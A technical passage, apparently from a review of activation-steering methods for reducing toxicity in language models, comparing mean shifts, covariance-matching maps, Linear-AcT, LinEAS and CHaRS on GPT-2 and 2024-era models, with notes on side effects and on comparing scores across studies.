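On WikiText, the gate selects exactly the same tokens for the shift and the full map. The text is fixed and the edit is at the last hidden layer, so the activations that reach the gate don't depend on which map follows it. On the selected tokens, the shift raised perplexity by 0.12 and the full map by 1.6, and the whole difference comes from the matrix.

The figures also roughly indicate how often the gate fires on harmless text. The increase in log loss from the gated full map was 8 percent of the increase from the ungated one, and for the shift it was about 12 percent. If editing harms every edited token equally, the gate sent about a tenth of the Wikipedia tokens to the map. The true share could be higher, since the gate picks activations close to the toxic mean, which the matrix should distort less.

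One reason why the matrix does more harm is that its effect depends on the context. GPT-2 computes a score for each token in its vocabulary as a linear function of the final activation, Uh, where U is a fixed matrix, and turns the scores into probabilities. If the edit comes after the model's final normalisation step, the mean shift changes the scores by

U(μ₂ − μ₁),

which is a fixed number for each token in the vocabulary. The shift makes some words less likely and others more likely, by the same amount in every sentence where the gate fires. It works like a list of penalties and bonuses for words. The full map adds a further term,

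U(W* − I)(h − μ₁),

which is different for every activation. This lets the map respond to context, but errors in W* can then also change the ranking of words in ways that have nothing to do with toxicity. With GPT-2 large's 1,280 coordinates, the covariance correction in the earlier Gaussian example would be about 320 times as noisy as the shift.

Without a gate, steering also damages harmless activations for a reason that would remain even if the engineer knew W* exactly. W* gives the toxic class the harmless covariance, so applying it to harmless activations distorts them. In the worked example with Σ₁ = diag(4, 1) and Σ₂ = diag(1, 4), the map is diag(½, 2), and the harmless class ends up with covariance diag(0.25, 16), so its second coordinate has four times the variance it should. A mean shift moves the harmless class too far in one direction but doesn't change its covariance.

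### Sentence ends and the middle of sentences

Singh and colleagues fitted the maps to the last token of each comment but steered every token that the model generates. The last token is often a full stop, while most generated tokens are words in the middle of a sentence, whose activations may have a different mean and covariance. Singh and colleagues did not test how much this mismatch worsens the results, which they could have done by refitting the maps to tokens from the middle of sentences.

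The mismatch should hurt the full map more than the shift. Suppose that toxic activations in the middle of a sentence have mean m instead of μ₁. The shift moves them by μ₂ − μ₁, and if the difference between toxic and harmless text is the same in both positions, this is the right correction. The full map moves their mean by

(μ₂ − μ₁) + (W* − I)(m − μ₁).

The additional term depends on how activations in the middle of a sentence differ from those at its end, which is unrelated to toxicity. In the worked example, with W* = diag(½, 2) and m − μ₁ = (0, 3), the term is (0, 3). Every mid-sentence activation would get an unwanted shift as large as the mean shift, (3, 0).

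The gate has the same weakness. It compares each activation with two means computed from activations at sentence ends, so a general difference between activations at different positions in a sentence can make it fire too often or too rarely.

### Newer models

Three later papers tested steering on RealToxicityPrompts with models from around 2024, and all three included Gemma 2 2B. Each had the model continue 1,000 of the prompts and reported the percentage of continuations that a RoBERTa-based classifier labelled toxic. The next table gives these percentages for Gemma 2 2B. Linear-AcT and LinEAS match one coordinate at a time, and CHaRS shifts clusters.

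| Method | Linear-AcT paper | LinEAS paper | CHaRS paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.17 | 4.00 | 2.93 |
| Mean shift (Mean-AcT) | 0.54 | – | – |
| Mean shift at all layers (CAA) | – | 0.80 | – |
| Shift along a classifier's direction (ITI-C) | 0.74 | 1.17 | – |
| Linear-AcT | 0.56 | 1.60 | 0.67 |
| LinEAS | – | 0.73 | – |
| CHaRS | – | – | 0.53 |
| Full mean-and-covariance map | – | – | – |

None of the three main tables includes a result for the full map. The closest substitute is the comparison between a mean shift and Linear-AcT, which also adjusts each coordinate's spread. Rodríguez and colleagues report that the two reduced toxicity about equally. On Gemma 2 2B, 0.54 percent of continuations were toxic with the mean shift and 0.56 percent with Linear-AcT. On Llama 3 8B, the rates were 1.38 and 1.35 percent, compared with 5.80 percent without steering.

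The researchers also asked another language model to judge the continuations. For Llama 3 8B, it labelled 5.6 percent as toxic after the mean shift and 6.7 percent after Linear-AcT. Side effects were also similar. Gemma's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell by 1.5 points after the mean shift and 1.8 after Linear-AcT. At least for toxicity, matching the variances one by one didn't improve on matching the means. Matching the correlations too could still help, but nobody in these studies tried it.

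Rodríguez and colleagues compared LinEAS with Linear-AcT on four models. LinEAS gave lower toxicity on Gemma 2 2B, Qwen 1.5B and Qwen 7B, and about the same on DeepSeek 7B (2.30 percent, against 2.23 for Linear-AcT). Linear-AcT did much worse on Gemma than in its own paper, with 1.60 percent instead of 0.56. This may be because the LinEAS experiments used a smaller training set, with 32 sentences per class, or because they applied Linear-AcT to attention outputs, while the original paper got its best Gemma result at normalisation layers.

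The mean shift results in the LinEAS paper show that a model can score low on toxicity because it is broken. CAA, which adds the difference in means, had almost no effect on toxicity at one middle layer. At all layers, it reduced Gemma's toxic continuations to 0.80 percent, but the MMLU score fell from 53 to 27 percent, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing. On DeepSeek 7B, it reduced toxic continuations to 0.07 percent, but perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 8.5 to over 1,000. The researchers discount these results because random sentences aren't toxic either. Mean-AcT damaged the model far less in the Linear-AcT paper, where the researchers fitted the layers in order and chose the best ones.

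The comparison also included models trained by reinforcement learning, with the classifier that scores the test also providing the reward. This gives reinforcement learning an unfair advantage, but LinEAS matched it on Qwen 1.5B and slightly beat it on Gemma. Reinforcement learning did better on TET, a harder set of 2,546 prompts. Qwen 7B gave toxic answers to 25 percent of these prompts without an edit, 15 percent with LinEAS and 7 percent after reinforcement learning. Fitting LinEAS took about nine minutes, while reinforcement learning took an hour and 39 minutes.

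A further experiment on Qwen 7B added a penalty to make LinEAS change fewer coordinates. Editing about 1 percent of them reduced toxicity as much as editing them all, and perplexity and MMLU improved. This is a reason to doubt that reducing toxicity requires a full matrix, since W* generally changes every coordinate. However, LinEAS edits many layers, so the result doesn't carry over directly to a single map at the last layer.

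Abdullaev and colleagues compared CHaRS with Linear-AcT on three models, also fitting the layers in order. On Llama 3 8B, toxic continuations fell from 4.80 percent to 1.93 with Linear-AcT and 1.23 with CHaRS. On Qwen2.5 7B, they fell from 3.43 percent to 1.80 with Linear-AcT and 1.03 with CHaRS. On Gemma, the rates were 0.67 percent with Linear-AcT and 0.53 with CHaRS, a difference about as large as the spread across runs. A variant of CHaRS that keeps only the main directions of variation among the cluster shifts did about as well.

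They write that CHaRS doesn't degrade general language ability relative to Linear-AcT or the unsteered model, but their table shows small losses. CHaRS had higher perplexity on Wikipedia text than Linear-AcT on all three models. On Gemma, MMLU fell from 53.0 to 50.7 with CHaRS and to 51.8 with Linear-AcT. As with the full map on GPT-2, the stronger reduction in toxicity came with a larger side effect. The table doesn't include a plain mean shift, so it is hard to tell how much the clusters contribute.

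In *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026) measure how far each layer's activation lies along the difference between the class means, and use a linear approximation of the later layers to choose a correction. They claim state-of-the-art control of toxicity, better than baseline steering methods. Their targets come from class means alone, so the method does not use the classes' covariances.

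### Comparing scores across studies

The GPT-2 figures aren't comparable to those for newer models. The toxic share of 0.25 for GPT-2 large is the fraction of prompts with at least one toxic continuation out of 25, while the 4 percent for Gemma is the fraction of single continuations that were toxic. A model that produces a toxic continuation 1 percent of the time would have a toxic share of 22 percent over 25 independent continuations. The scorers also differ, since Singh and colleagues used Perspective and the later papers used a RoBERTa-based classifier.

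Perspective scores are hard to compare even within the 2024 table, because Singh and colleagues took the other methods' results from the 2023 paper on Goodtriever and scored their own outputs separately. Google can change the model behind Perspective, so the same sentence may get a different score in a later year. Small gaps, such as the one between DAPT at 0.27 and the full map at 0.29, could come from such a change. The comparison between the mean shift and the full map is safer, because the researchers generated and scored both sets of outputs for the same study.

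A downloadable classifier removes that source of drift, but the figures still vary between papers. Unsteered Gemma 2 2B produced toxic continuations 4.17 percent of the time in the Linear-AcT paper and 2.93 percent in the CHaRS paper. The studies sampled prompts separately and may have used different generation settings. The gap between the two unsteered figures is nine times the gap between the Linear-AcT and CHaRS methods on the same model, so methods are comparable only within one study.
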